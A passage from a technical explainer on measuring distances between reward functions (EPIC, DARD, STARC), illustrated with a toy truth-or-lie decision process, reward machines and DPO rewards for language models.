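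The bound can be very loose. A bonus of 0.2 for each wait made it best to wait forever, so an agent that follows the reward with the bonus loses the whole return of 1. With equal weights, the EPIC distance between this reward and the original is only about 0.10. K is 8 and the size of the original reward is 0.5, so the bound on regret is 640D, or about 62, which is uninformative because the agent can lose at most 1. The distance would have to fall below 1/640 before the theorem ruled out a total loss. The theorem still guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

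Gleave and colleagues do not prove a lower bound on regret, and they argue that no distance between rewards can give one that holds in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, and the rewards don't depend on the action, then all policies have the same expected return, so the regret is zero however much the rewards differ. If the rewards do depend on the action, policies can still differ in return.

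### EPIC in practice

Gleave and colleagues first computed the distance for pairs of hand-written rewards. Two rewards for a 3-by-3 grid had the same best policy as long as every move went where the agent intended, but their EPIC distance was 0.27. One of them included a penalty of 4 for falling off a cliff. On a slippery grid, the best policy under that reward took a detour along the top row, although this reduced the reward by 1, while the best policy under the other still took the middle row. A rollout on the grid without slipping would not have shown the difference.

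In a second task, an agent accelerated left or right along a line to reach the origin. For pairs of equivalent rewards, EPIC gave distances below 0.001. Correlating the returns of whole episodes gave a distance of 0.56 for one such pair, because shaping shifts the returns from different starting points by different amounts. A search for the closest member of the other reward's class gave 0.58 for the same pair, because the search was inaccurate. The search took 31 hours for all the comparisons, while EPIC took less than two hours and a rougher version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

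In the third task, a maze, the agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Four methods produced the learned rewards: regression on the true reward values, preferences between trajectories, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with rewards on states or on states and actions. The researchers built a fifth reward, Mirage, as a trap. It matched the true reward except near a "mirage" far from the goal, where it was higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, with coverage from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. The last two columns give the true return of a policy trained on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

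| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, same maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
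| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, those with small distances also had good returns in both mazes, and the choice of coverage changed each distance by less than a factor of two. The adversarial methods also produced policies during training that did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the finished rewards failed. The rewards were therefore adequate on the transitions that the first policies made but wrong elsewhere.

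Mirage's EPIC distance depends heavily on coverage. The random policy rarely came near the mirage and the expert even more rarely, so with either of them EPIC placed Mirage closer to the true reward than any learned reward. With the mixture, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397. That was still about the same as the distance of the adversarial reward on states and less than half that of the other adversarial reward, although Mirage's return was among the worst in the table.

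### DARD: keep to transitions that can happen

EPIC's averages pair every state with every other, whether or not the agent can get from one to the other. In settle-or-wait, they include the reward for settling and finding the offer still open. A person who writes a reward as a formula can supply values for impossible transitions, but a neural network that learned its reward from data had no examples of them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The network's output for such a transition is likely to be arbitrary, and it affects the canonical form of ordinary transitions through the averages.

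Their alternative is DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, which uses a model of the dynamics. The formula becomes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ a state that can follow s′. The potentials cancel as before, and the Pearson distance completes the comparison. In the last term, however, S″ follows s′ and not S′, so some impossible transitions remain. Wulfe and colleagues expect them to be at least close to possible ones.

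The researchers tested DARD on a task where an agent steers between bouncing balls to a goal. One reward was equivalent to the true reward on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. A reward network trained by regression had a distance of 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD, and policies trained on it did at least as well as policies trained on the true reward. When the researchers trained the network on impossible transitions too, its EPIC distance fell to 0.01, which confirms that its errors on those transitions had caused the high EPIC distance.

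The second task was Reacher, in which a simulated robot arm moves its tip to a target. Policies trained on a regression reward had a return of 82, compared with 33 for those trained on a reward learned from preferences. EPIC ranked the two rewards in the wrong order, with a distance of 0.18 for the regression reward and 0.17 for the preference reward. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.05 and 0.06, but a difference of 0.01 is little indication of such a drop in return.

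DARD works poorly when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, as with a reward for being near a goal. All the transitions it compares then have almost the same reward, so small errors in a learned reward dominate the result. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in the maze that EPIC had handled well, and they advise against using DARD in such environments.

### STARC: compare advantages

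Neither EPIC nor DARD removes S′-redistribution, which leaves average rewards unchanged. The STARC framework (Standardised Reward Comparison) by Skalse and colleagues removes both shaping and S′-redistribution. Its simplest canonicalization uses any fixed policy π, for instance one that acts at random, and sets

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γVπ(S′) − Vπ(s)],

averaging over the next states S′ under the environment's dynamics. The first two terms make up Qπ(s, a), so the result is the advantage of action a over the fixed policy. Shaping leaves advantages unchanged, as does S′-redistribution, and what remains is exactly the part of the reward that can affect the ranking of policies, up to scale.

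STARC then divides each canonicalized reward by its norm, a measure of overall size, to remove the scale, unless the reward is zero everywhere. Finally, it measures the distance between the two results. The user can choose the norm and the distance, so STARC is a family of pseudometrics. EPIC canonicalizes rewards differently but otherwise follows the same steps, since the Pearson distance it uses is half the Euclidean distance between two canonicalized rewards scaled to length 1.

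Suppose the fixed policy in settle-or-wait chooses between settling and waiting with equal probability. Under the original reward, settling has an advantage of 0.09 and waiting −0.09. Adding the bonus of 0.2 for each wait swaps these values. The STARC distance between the two rewards is therefore the largest possible, whereas the EPIC distance is 0.10. The STARC result is correct for this environment, because an agent that settles more often does better under the original reward and worse under the one with the bonus.

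Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards have the same policy ordering. They also prove two bounds. Take any two policies such that R₂ scores π₂ at least as high as π₁, so that a switch from π₁ to π₂ looks harmless under R₂. For some constant U, the loss under R₁ then satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where max J₁ and min J₁ are the returns of the best and worst policies under R₁. They call a distance with this property sound. The second theorem states that, for some constant L above zero, there are always two such policies with

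J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

This property is called completeness, and it makes a small distance necessary as well as sufficient for a small worst-case regret. This holds because a STARC distance is equivalent to the angle between the two rewards after we project them onto the region of possible visit frequencies.

Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues call their result "essentially a complete answer" to the problem of measuring reward differences. But the constants depend on the environment, and which of two learned rewards is closer to the true reward can still vary with the choice of STARC distance.

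Skalse and colleagues' definition of regret is also stricter than the one in EPIC's theorem, because it covers every pair of policies and not only the optimal ones. Suppose one reward function gives 1, 0 and −1 for telling the truth, dodging and lying, and a second gives 1, −1 and 0. Both have the same best policy, but switching from always dodging to always lying raises the second reward and lowers the first by half of the range between its best and worst policies. The STARC distance between them is therefore above zero, even though an agent that always finds the best policy would lose nothing by optimizing one instead of the other. Skalse and colleagues say that a weaker definition of regret might allow more permissive distances.

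### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95, and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in them. For this test, they computed regret from optimal policies only and measured how closely 223 pseudometrics correlated with it. The table shows some of the correlations. The L₁ norm adds up absolute values, the L₂ norm is the Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value.

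| Canonicalization | Norms | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | L₂ | 0.778 |
| DARD | L₂ | 0.782 |
| STARC, with advantages | L₂ | 0.856 |
| STARC, with advantages | L₁ | 0.873 |
| EPIC | L∞, weighted for scaling | 0.052 |

With the same norms on both sides, the STARC canonicalization beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations. Eight of the ten best pseudometrics used it. The last row shows that a bad norm can do far more damage than a bad canonicalization. The comparison favours STARC in one respect, because STARC measures regret in a known environment, while EPIC doesn't use the dynamics.

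Exact computation is feasible only in small environments. For larger ones, Skalse and colleagues estimate the value of the fixed policy with a neural network and sample transitions for the rest. They tried this on Reacher, with hand-written rewards and a distance that runs from 0 to 2. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target and 1.38 for a random reward. For the negative of the true reward, it was 1.71 instead of 2. They suspect that errors accumulate instead of cancelling because the estimate adds up absolute differences. The estimates rank the rewards correctly, so someone could use them to choose among candidate rewards. But a user couldn't tell from the 0.90 alone that the two rewards were equivalent, and an estimate like this can't serve as a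 bound on regret.

### One environment or all of them

EPIC is meant to recognize rewards that are equivalent under all dynamics, while STARC is meant to recognize rewards that are equivalent under one specific set of dynamics. Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's approach makes it unreliable. They prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment by taking two opposite rewards, shrinking them, and adding the same large S′-redistribution to both.

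Suppose an agent presses a red or a blue button at each step, and a fair coin then decides the next state. One reward function gives 1 for red and −1 for blue, and a second gives the reverse. Both also give 1,000 for heads and −1,000 for tails. The agent can't influence the coin, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Their EPIC distance is only 0.001, because the coin accounts for almost all the variation in both. STARC averages over the coin and puts the two rewards as far apart as possible.

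EPIC's regret bound still holds here because it grows with the size of the reward, which is about 1,000. The best and worst policies differ by only 20 when the discount is 0.9. Skalse and colleagues reply that regret matters in proportion to what an agent can gain or lose, and by that standard a loss of 20 is the worst possible result here.

But the small EPIC distance does reflect that the two rewards can favour the same action when the agent can influence the coin. If pressing red makes heads come up 51% of the time, red gains an average of 20 per step from the coin. The first reward is then worth 21 on average for red and −1 for blue, and the second 19 for red and 1 for blue, so both favour red. Someone who can't rule out a future agent influencing the coin has reason to treat the two rewards as nearly the same objective. Similarly, the bonus in settle-or-wait no longer changed the best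 choice once each wait carried an even chance of losing the offer.

A second counterexample applies even to someone who cares about all environments. Suppose only one action in one state earns anything. The first reward gives 1 if the action leads to one state and 0.1 if it leads to another, and the second swaps the two numbers. Under any dynamics, a policy's return then depends only on how often it takes that action, so the two rewards always rank policies alike. But their EPIC distance is above zero, because they differ by more than shaping and scaling. The counterexample would fail if another action in the same state earned 0.5, because under some dynamics the two rewards would then disagree about which action was better.

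DARD fails in a similar way. One example is a process that cycles through three states whatever the agent does, with two rewards that are zero on every possible transition but differ on the impossible ones. Every policy then has zero return under both rewards, but the DARD distance between them can be positive because its last term includes impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues also note that canonicalizing a reward twice with DARD can give a different result from doing it once, and that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD.

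Skalse and colleagues answer the objection that STARC requires the dynamics by arguing that samples are enough, and that an evaluator who cares about a different environment can use samples from that one. This is a good answer when the evaluator has access to the environment. If nobody can sample the environment yet, EPIC's bound still applies. Skalse and colleagues have also extended that bound to all pairs of policies, with a constant that doesn't depend on the dynamics.

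### Missing data and recent uses

EPIC also becomes unreliable when the data contain only a small fraction of the transitions in its formula. In a 10-by-10 grid, an agent that can move only to neighbouring cells can make fewer than 400 transitions, but EPIC averages over at least 10,000. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, simulated the effect with eight states and a constant reward plus random shaping, with potentials of up to 20. The canonical form should always be 0, and with complete data it was. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. The potentials no longer cancel when transitions are missing, because the standard estimate divides each sum by the number of transitions it should contain rather than the number it does contain.

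Nyanhongo and colleagues' method, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, averages mostly over next states that follow in the data and adds four terms to cancel the potentials left over. They report that it beat EPIC and DARD in environments ranging from grids to the strategy game StarCraft II. In one test, they inferred rewards from agents' behaviour and used the distances to identify which agent each reward came from. Their theoretical case for the method assumes that the data include nearly all transitions that follow the environment's normal course, a strong assumption when data are sparse.

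They set STARC aside because it needs the value of a policy, and computing that can take nearly as much computation as the policy training that reward distances are supposed to avoid. In large environments, the computation is substantial. But the policy is fixed, so there is no need to search for a good one, and Skalse and colleagues point out that the values may even come from a separate environment designed to make them easy to compute.

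Researchers have also begun to apply these distances. Skalse and Abate use STARC to study how much error in the model of a planner an inference can tolerate. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers distances particularly suitable when a dataset contains the true rewards, because an evaluator can then skip policy training. When the true reward exists only as someone's preferences, the evaluator has no such numbers to compare with. For reward designers, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a measure based on preference orderings. As with preferences over lotteries, shaping can change these orderings when the options start in different states.

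Several projects have used EPIC to judge learned rewards. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) also uses the EPIC distance in training, where a reward model for robots learns by reducing it. A low distance after such training shows only that the rewards are close on the transitions in the training data. The Mirage reward had a distance of almost zero on an expert's transitions, but policies trained on it still went to the wrong place.

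## An action-scored reward and its rewrite on states that record actions

Tell-or-lie has a single state, but recording past acts requires several, so we must define both rewards on the larger set of states before we can apply any of these criteria or distances. The derivation below is our own and applies the published definitions to this case.

### Putting both rewards on the same states

The augmented process has three states, "blank", "told" and "lied", and the agent starts in "blank". From any state, telling the truth leads to "told" and lying leads to "lied", so the agent never returns to "blank". Of the 18 combinations of state, act and next state, 6 are possible transitions.

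Planning researchers have long handled rewards that depend on the past by adding the relevant history to the state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) gives the example of rewarding an agent only the first time it reaches a goal, which takes one extra bit to record whether the agent has reached it before. Following work by Bacchus and colleagues from 1996, it calls the larger process equivalent to the original if acts have the same effects as before and each feasible sequence of original states matches exactly one sequence of expanded states, with the same rewards. In tell-or-lie we have to match sequences of acts instead, since the original process has only one state and so only one sequence of states. Each sequence of acts produces exactly one sequence of records.

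The original reward, r, carries over unchanged. It gives 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie, regardless of the record before or after the action. An agent that ignores the record and tells the truth with probability p still has an expected return of 20p − 10.

### Two ways to pay for the record

The first rewrite pays when the agent arrives in a state, so we call it the arrival rewrite:

R₁(x, a, x′) = 1 if x′ is "told", −1 if x′ is "lied", and 0 if x′ is "blank".

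R₁ equals r on every possible transition, because the agent arrives in "told" exactly when it has told the truth. The two differ on the 12 impossible transitions. For instance, if an agent could tell the truth and arrive in "lied", r would give 1 and R₁ would give −1.

The second rewrite looks only at the current state, so it pays for an act one step later. We call it the delayed rewrite:

R₂(x, a, x′) = g(x), where g(told) = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, g(lied) = −1/0.9 ≈ −1.11 and g(blank) = 0.

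Dividing by 0.9 makes up for the delay, since a reward of 1.11 on the next step is worth 1 now.

The two rewrites differ by potential shaping. The arrival rewrite equals 0.9g(x′) on every transition. If we shape it with the potential Φ = −g, we get

R₁(x, a, x′) + 0.9Φ(x′) − Φ(x) = 0.9g(x′) − 0.9g(x′) + g(x) = g(x),

which is the delayed rewrite. This holds on all 18 transitions. Since r equals the arrival rewrite on the possible ones, the delayed rewrite differs from r there by the same shaping.

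The table shows the rewards for an agent that tells the truth, lies once and then tells the truth twice.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | truth | lie | truth | truth |
| r | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrival rewrite | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed rewrite | 0 | 1.11 | −1.11 | 1.11 |

An agent that starts in "blank" and always tells the truth gets the same return under the delayed rewrite as under r:

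0 + 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.81 × 1.11 + … = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

If it lies on the first step and tells the truth from then on, the return is −1 + 9 = 8, also as before. Telling the truth is worth 2 more than lying in the other states too. From "told", the truth is worth 11.11 and a lie 9.11, and from "lied", the truth is worth 8.89 and a lie 6.89.

The construction works for any finite process with a discount above zero. Each augmented state must contain the current state, the previous state and the previous action, and g is the reward for the previous step divided by the discount. The reward can also depend on the outcome of that step, because the outcome is the current state. A reward on transitions can therefore always be rewritten as a reward on states alone, though this requires more states. The can-collecting robot, with two states and three actions, would need up to 14 states.

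### The verdict of each criterion

The table compares each rewrite with r on the augmented states. The EPIC values assume that both records and both acts are equally likely.

| Criterion | Arrival rewrite and r | Delayed rewrite and r |
|---|---|---|
| Identity as functions | different | different |
| Returns of trajectories from "blank" | same | same |
| Q-function of a policy | same | different |
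| Policy ordering | same | same |
| Set of optimal policies | same | same |
| Soft policy at fixed β | same | same |
| EPIC, all transitions count | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| EPIC, only possible transitions count | 0 | 0 |
| STARC | 0 | 0 |

Most of these verdicts follow from the transformations involved. Skalse and colleagues classify any change to the rewards of impossible transitions as a special case of S′-redistribution. The arrival rewrite changes r in this way, and potential shaping then turns the arrival rewrite into the delayed one. Neither transformation affects the policy ordering, the optimal policies or the soft policies. At β = 1, a soft-optimal agent tells the truth with probability 0.881 under all three rewards, whatever the record shows.

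Shaping changes the Q-function, which is higher by g(x) in each state x under the delayed rewrite. Returns from "blank" stay the same because the potential there is zero. If the process could also start in "told" or "lied", the delayed rewrite would raise or lower every return from those states by 1.11. That could change preferences over lotteries, but not the policy ordering.

The STARC distance can be computed from advantages. Under r, with a fixed policy that tells the truth half the time, telling the truth has an advantage of 1 and lying has an advantage of −1. The arrival rewrite gives the same advantages. Under the delayed rewrite, the reward g(x) is the same for both acts, so it cancels. All three rewards have the same canonical form, so the distances between them are zero.

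Comparing fragments can still distinguish the delayed rewrite from r. A single step in which the agent tells the truth after a lie scores 1 under r and −1.11 under the delayed rewrite. A judge who scores single steps by the delayed rewrite would appear to dislike honesty after a lie, although the −1.11 is for the lie.

### Why EPIC gives two answers

To compute the EPIC distances, we write the truth and the record "told" as +1, and a lie and the record "lied" as −1. We can leave out "blank", since the agent never returns to it. The three rewards are then

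r = a, R₁ = x′ and R₂ = x/0.9.

EPIC's canonicalization adds three averages to each reward. For r and R₁ these averages are all zero, because +1 and −1 are equally likely, so the canonical forms are a and x′. For the delayed rewrite,

C(R₂) = x/0.9 + 0.9 × x′/0.9 − x/0.9 − 0 = x′,

which is the same as for the arrival rewrite. So both distances from r depend on how closely the act a correlates with the next record x′.

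If all eight transitions have equal weight, a and x′ agree on four and disagree on the other four, so their correlation is 0 and the distance is √((1 − 0)/2) = 0.707. If only the four possible transitions have weight, a and x′ always agree, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. More generally, if we spread a total weight of w evenly over the impossible transitions and the rest evenly over the possible ones, the correlation is 1 − 2w and the distance is √w. A weight of just 1% on impossible transitions gives a distance of 0.1.

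Gleave and colleagues' definition of equivalence also covers impossible transitions, since another environment may allow them. Under this definition, r and the arrival rewrite are not equivalent, because r depends on the act and no potential on states can cancel that dependence. If the record could be wrong, r and the arrival rewrite might favour different acts. The two rewrites are equivalent to each other, so they have the same optimal policies under all dynamics, including those that produce false records.

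The EPIC distance depends on the choice of coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all realistic transitions, for example with data from a policy that acts at random. Such data contain only possible transitions, so the distance is 0. Skalse and colleagues define EPIC with the same independent draws of states and actions in both of its steps, which gives 0.707. They warn that if the two steps use different distributions, which is necessary to get 0, some of EPIC's theoretical results no longer hold.

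Wulfe and colleagues accept that two rewards which agree on transitions like those in the data but differ elsewhere "could justifiably be regarded as different" when nothing more is known about the dynamics. In our example, we also know that the record is accurate, because we stipulated it. The 0.707 therefore matters only to someone who may deploy the reward with an unreliable record.

The calculation also relies on having a formula for each reward. For a learned reward, EPIC's averages would include transitions where the agent tells the truth but the next record is "lied", and a network trained on accurate records has no examples of these. DARD avoids this problem here if the data cover all the possible transitions, because the next record depends only on the act, so DARD's averages include only possible transitions. The distance is then 0 if the correlation also uses only possible transitions.

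### When the equivalence holds

The argument holds only if each act always leads to the state that records it. Otherwise, the arrival rewrite differs from r on at least one transition that can occur.

The delayed rewrite also needs the episode to run one step longer. Suppose the agent answers a single question and the process ends. Under r it gets 1 or −1. The delayed rewrite scores only the record at the start of the step, which is "blank", so the agent gets 0 either way. If the process runs for one more step, the agent receives 1.11 or −1.11 for its answer, which is worth 1 or −1 after discounting. The extra step must not count as another occasion to tell the truth or lie, or r would score it too.

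The extra step is needed because a potential has to be zero where an episode ends. The potential −g is not zero on "told" or "lied", so stopping there leaves a term in the return that cancels the reward for the last act. The extra step takes the agent to a final state where the potential is zero. In a run of 200 questions, omitting this step affects only the last answer. In settle-or-wait, where settling ends the episode, omitting it would remove the whole reward for settling, and the agent would have no reason to prefer settling to waiting forever.

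The discount must also be above zero. With a discount of zero, only the immediate reward counts. The delayed rewrite bases that reward on a record that the current action can't change, so every policy has a return of 0 from "blank". The arrival rewrite still works, since it gives its reward on the same step as r.

The size of the reward matters for some criteria. A designer might give a reward of 1 for "told" and −1 for "lied", without dividing by 0.9. This scales the delayed rewrite by 0.9, so always telling the truth is worth 9 and the gap between the acts is 1.8. The policy ordering stays the same and the STARC distance stays zero, but a soft-optimal agent at β = 1 tells the truth 86% of the time instead of 88%.

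The missing factor can change which act is best if the agent has other rewards. Suppose lying also saves effort, which gives an immediate reward of 1.9. Under r, telling the truth is worth 1 and lying is worth −1 + 1.9 = 0.9, so telling the truth is better. If the rewards of 1 and −1 are given for the record instead, the discount reduces them to 0.9 and −0.9. Telling the truth is then worth 0.9 and lying is worth −0.9 + 1.9 = 1, so lying is better. Dividing the rewards for the record by the discount restores the original choice.

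For the same reason, the delayed rewrite matches r at only one discount. If the discount falls to 0.5 but the payments stay at 1.11 and −1.11, the gap between the acts shrinks from 2 to 1.11. A soft-optimal agent then tells the truth 75% of the time, compared with 88% under r or the arrival rewrite. Changing the discount would distinguish the delayed rewrite from r, as with the kitchen and the left door.

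### New policies and new potentials

The augmented process has policies that the original does not. An agent that can see the record can alternate, telling the truth after a lie and lying after the truth. If it starts with the truth, it gets a return of 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … = 0.53. In the original process, a policy has to use the same probabilities at every step, so it can't alternate.

In general, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* describes, a policy that depends only on the current expanded state corresponds to a history-dependent policy on the original states with the same value. Every policy on the original states also has a counterpart on the expanded states that ignores the record. The additional policies, which use the record, do not raise the highest return in tell-or-lie, because no agent can do better than tell the truth at every step.

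The augmented states make equal policy ordering a stricter test. In the original process, a reward could only favour honesty, favour lying or favour neither. On the augmented states, the visit frequencies fill a three-dimensional region, so a reward can also favour alternating between the two or repeating the last act. The rewrites pass this stricter test too, since they differ from r only by S′-redistribution and shaping.

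There are also more potentials. Each record can now have its own, which is what makes the delayed rewrite possible. Written on the original states, its bonus is

−r(aₜ) + r(aₜ₋₁)/γ.

This is the look-back advice of Wiewiora and colleagues, with the negative of each action's reward as its potential. Look-back advice needs the previous action, which the augmented state supplies. Skalse and colleagues expect such bonuses to add new invariances when rewards can depend on history, but they leave the analysis to future work.

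### Modelling a task and inferring a reward

Skalse and colleagues remark that the choice of domain is usually a formality for modelling a task but can matter for modelling data, and the test case illustrates this. A designer who needs a reward on states can add a record of the action to the state and use the delayed rewrite, and the agent has the same reasons to tell the truth as before.

For someone modelling a data source, choosing between the two rewards means making an assumption about the agent. Suppose an observer sees a soft-optimal agent tell the truth 88% of the time and knows that β = 1. Two accounts of the agent's reward fit this behaviour equally well. If the reward depends only on the act, telling the truth is worth 2 more than lying. If it depends only on the augmented state, "told" is worth 2.22 more than "lied".

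Restricting the domain makes the second answer look more certain than it is. Skalse and colleagues point out that a narrower domain can only reduce the ambiguity, because it removes S′-redistribution and usually some of the shaping. For a reward on the augmented states alone, the only changes still allowed are adding the same constant to "told" and "lied" and choosing any reward for "blank". This fixes the gap at 2.22, but only because the observer has already ruled out that the agent cares about the act.

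With access to the records, the adversarial method with state-only rewards could fit this behaviour as a preference for honest records. An observer who sees the answers but not the record might not know which auxiliary states to include. If that observer used a reward on the original single state, they would predict that the agent lies half the time, which the data contradict.

### Reward machines

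The three records form a small example of a reward machine, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) presents as a way to write down rewards that depend on the past. A reward machine has its own finite set of states, separate from the environment's. A labelling function maps each transition in the environment to the relevant events that have just happened. These events move the machine between states, and the machine's state determines how it rewards the agent.

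In one example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent moves around an office to deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a state that means "no coffee yet" and moves to another state when the agent picks up coffee. Reaching the office from that state brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while stepping on a decoration ends it with no reward. The reward for stepping into the office therefore depends on whether the agent has already picked up coffee, which a reward on pairs of an environment state and a machine state can express but a reward on position alone can't. They observe that the process on these pairs gives every policy the same expected return as the environment with the machine attached.

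The two rewrites correspond to two standard machines from computer science. A Mealy machine produces an output on each move between states, like the arrival rewrite, and a Moore machine produces an output based only on its current state, like the delayed rewrite. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a Mealy machine can need fewer states and that its first output, unlike a Moore machine's, can depend on the first input. In tell-or-lie, a Mealy machine needs only one state, with a reward of 1 on a loop for the truth and −1 on a loop for a lie. A Moore machine that outputs numbers needs all three states, and its first output is the 0 for "blank", whatever the agent does. If the machine stops as soon as it enters a final state, the agent never receives the reward attached to that state, so the delayed rewrite needs an extra step.

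Potentials can also depend on the machine's state. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small decision process and set each state's potential to minus the best return from that state. In the coffee task with a discount of 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the agent has the coffee, −1 while it carries the coffee, and 0 at the end. The same corridor square can therefore have two potentials, but the optimal policies on the pairs stay the same.

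The rewrites require a machine whose next state is determined by its current state and the latest events. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) uses a more general machine that can allow several next states, and the agent picks one as part of its action. If a lie allowed both "lied" and "told" as the next record, the agent could lie and pick the record of an honest act. With discounted rewards, the best policies here still need only the current states of the process and the machine, which is equivalent to using finite memory in the original process.

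Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a finite machine can express a history-dependent reward only if a finite set of regular expressions (patterns built from sequences, choices and repetitions) can distinguish the relevant histories. Such a machine can reward an agent for alternating between truth and lies, but it can't keep an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a state.

Recording the entire history would remove this restriction, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) uses a more compact record for an agent that combines several objectives with different discounts. The weight of each objective has to change over time, because a patient objective discounts later rewards less than an impatient one. The state therefore includes one number for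 each objective, which the agent multiplies at every step by the ratio of that objective's discount to the combined discount. If these are 0.99 and 0.9, the number grows by 10% per step. It can take infinitely many values, so no finite machine could hold it, but the agent doesn't have to store more numbers as the history gets longer.

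## Rewards on the output of language models

A language model works in a process whose states already record the whole history. It writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one in view of everything before it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe this as a decision process:

- the starting state is the prompt;
- every later state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far;
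- an action is the next token;
- the next state is the old state with the new token appended.

The episode ends when the model writes an end token. Researchers usually apply no discount here, so the return of a response is the sum of its rewards.

Adding a token to a given text always produces the same longer text, and that text shows which token was added. A reward for writing the token is therefore the same as a reward for arriving at the longer text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the first notation in its main text and the second in its appendix. In tell-or-lie we had to add a record to the states and stipulate that it was accurate, but here the text itself is the record. The two rewards don't always match if the second depends only on the characters a reader sees, because a model can often write the same word as one token or as two, and such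 a reward treats both the same.

Because each action has only one possible next state, S′-redistribution has nothing to redistribute. Shaping, on the other hand, covers far more than usual. Take any two rewards on tokens, r and r′, and let Φ(s) be the sum of r′ − r over the tokens written so far. Each text has only one history, so this sum is well defined, and

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every token. Any change to the reward thus has the form of potential shaping, and the form alone guarantees nothing. Everything depends on the condition at the end of the episode. For each prompt, Φ must have the same value at the end of every response, which means that the change must add the same total to all of them.

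### The class behind direct preference optimization

Developers often learn a reward from human comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers usually model the annotator as the noisy judge described earlier, whose choices depend on the difference between the two returns. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text for which the learned reward is accurate.

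Write x for the prompt, y for the response and κ for the weight of the penalty. The objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − κ E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))],

where both averages are over responses from the model π. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write β for this weight, but it corresponds to 1/β in the formulas for soft policies. They give the optimum as

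π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/κ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/κ) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that, for each prompt, the objective equals κ log Z(x) minus κ times the divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second vanishes only when π equals π*.

Suppose a model can answer a question with the truth, for a reward of 1, or a lie, for a reward of −1, and the reference model lies 90% of the time. With κ = 1, the optimal model tells the truth 45% of the time. If the reference model lied only half the time, the optimal model would tell the truth 88% of the time, as the soft-optimal agent does in tell-or-lie.

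Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x). Such a function cancels when an annotator compares two responses to one prompt. It also cancels in the optimum, because it multiplies Z(x) by the same factor as every term in the sum. The converse holds too. Taking logarithms of the optimum gives

r(x, y) = κ log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + κ log Z(x),

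so two rewards with the same optimum, reference model and κ can differ only in the last term, which depends on the prompt alone. In terms of shaping, f(x) is minus the potential of the prompt. Comparisons between responses to different prompts could fix these potentials relative to one another, but annotators don't usually compare a poem about autumn with an answer to a tax question.

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not give an equivalent reward. The reward appears in the optimum only as r/κ, so the multiplication has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient κ by that constant.

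| Rewards for truth and lie | κ | Optimal model tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 1 | 45% |
| 6 and 4 | 1 | 45% |
| 2 and −2 | 1 | 86% |
| 1 and −1 | 0.5 | 86% |
| 2 and −2 | 2 | 45% |

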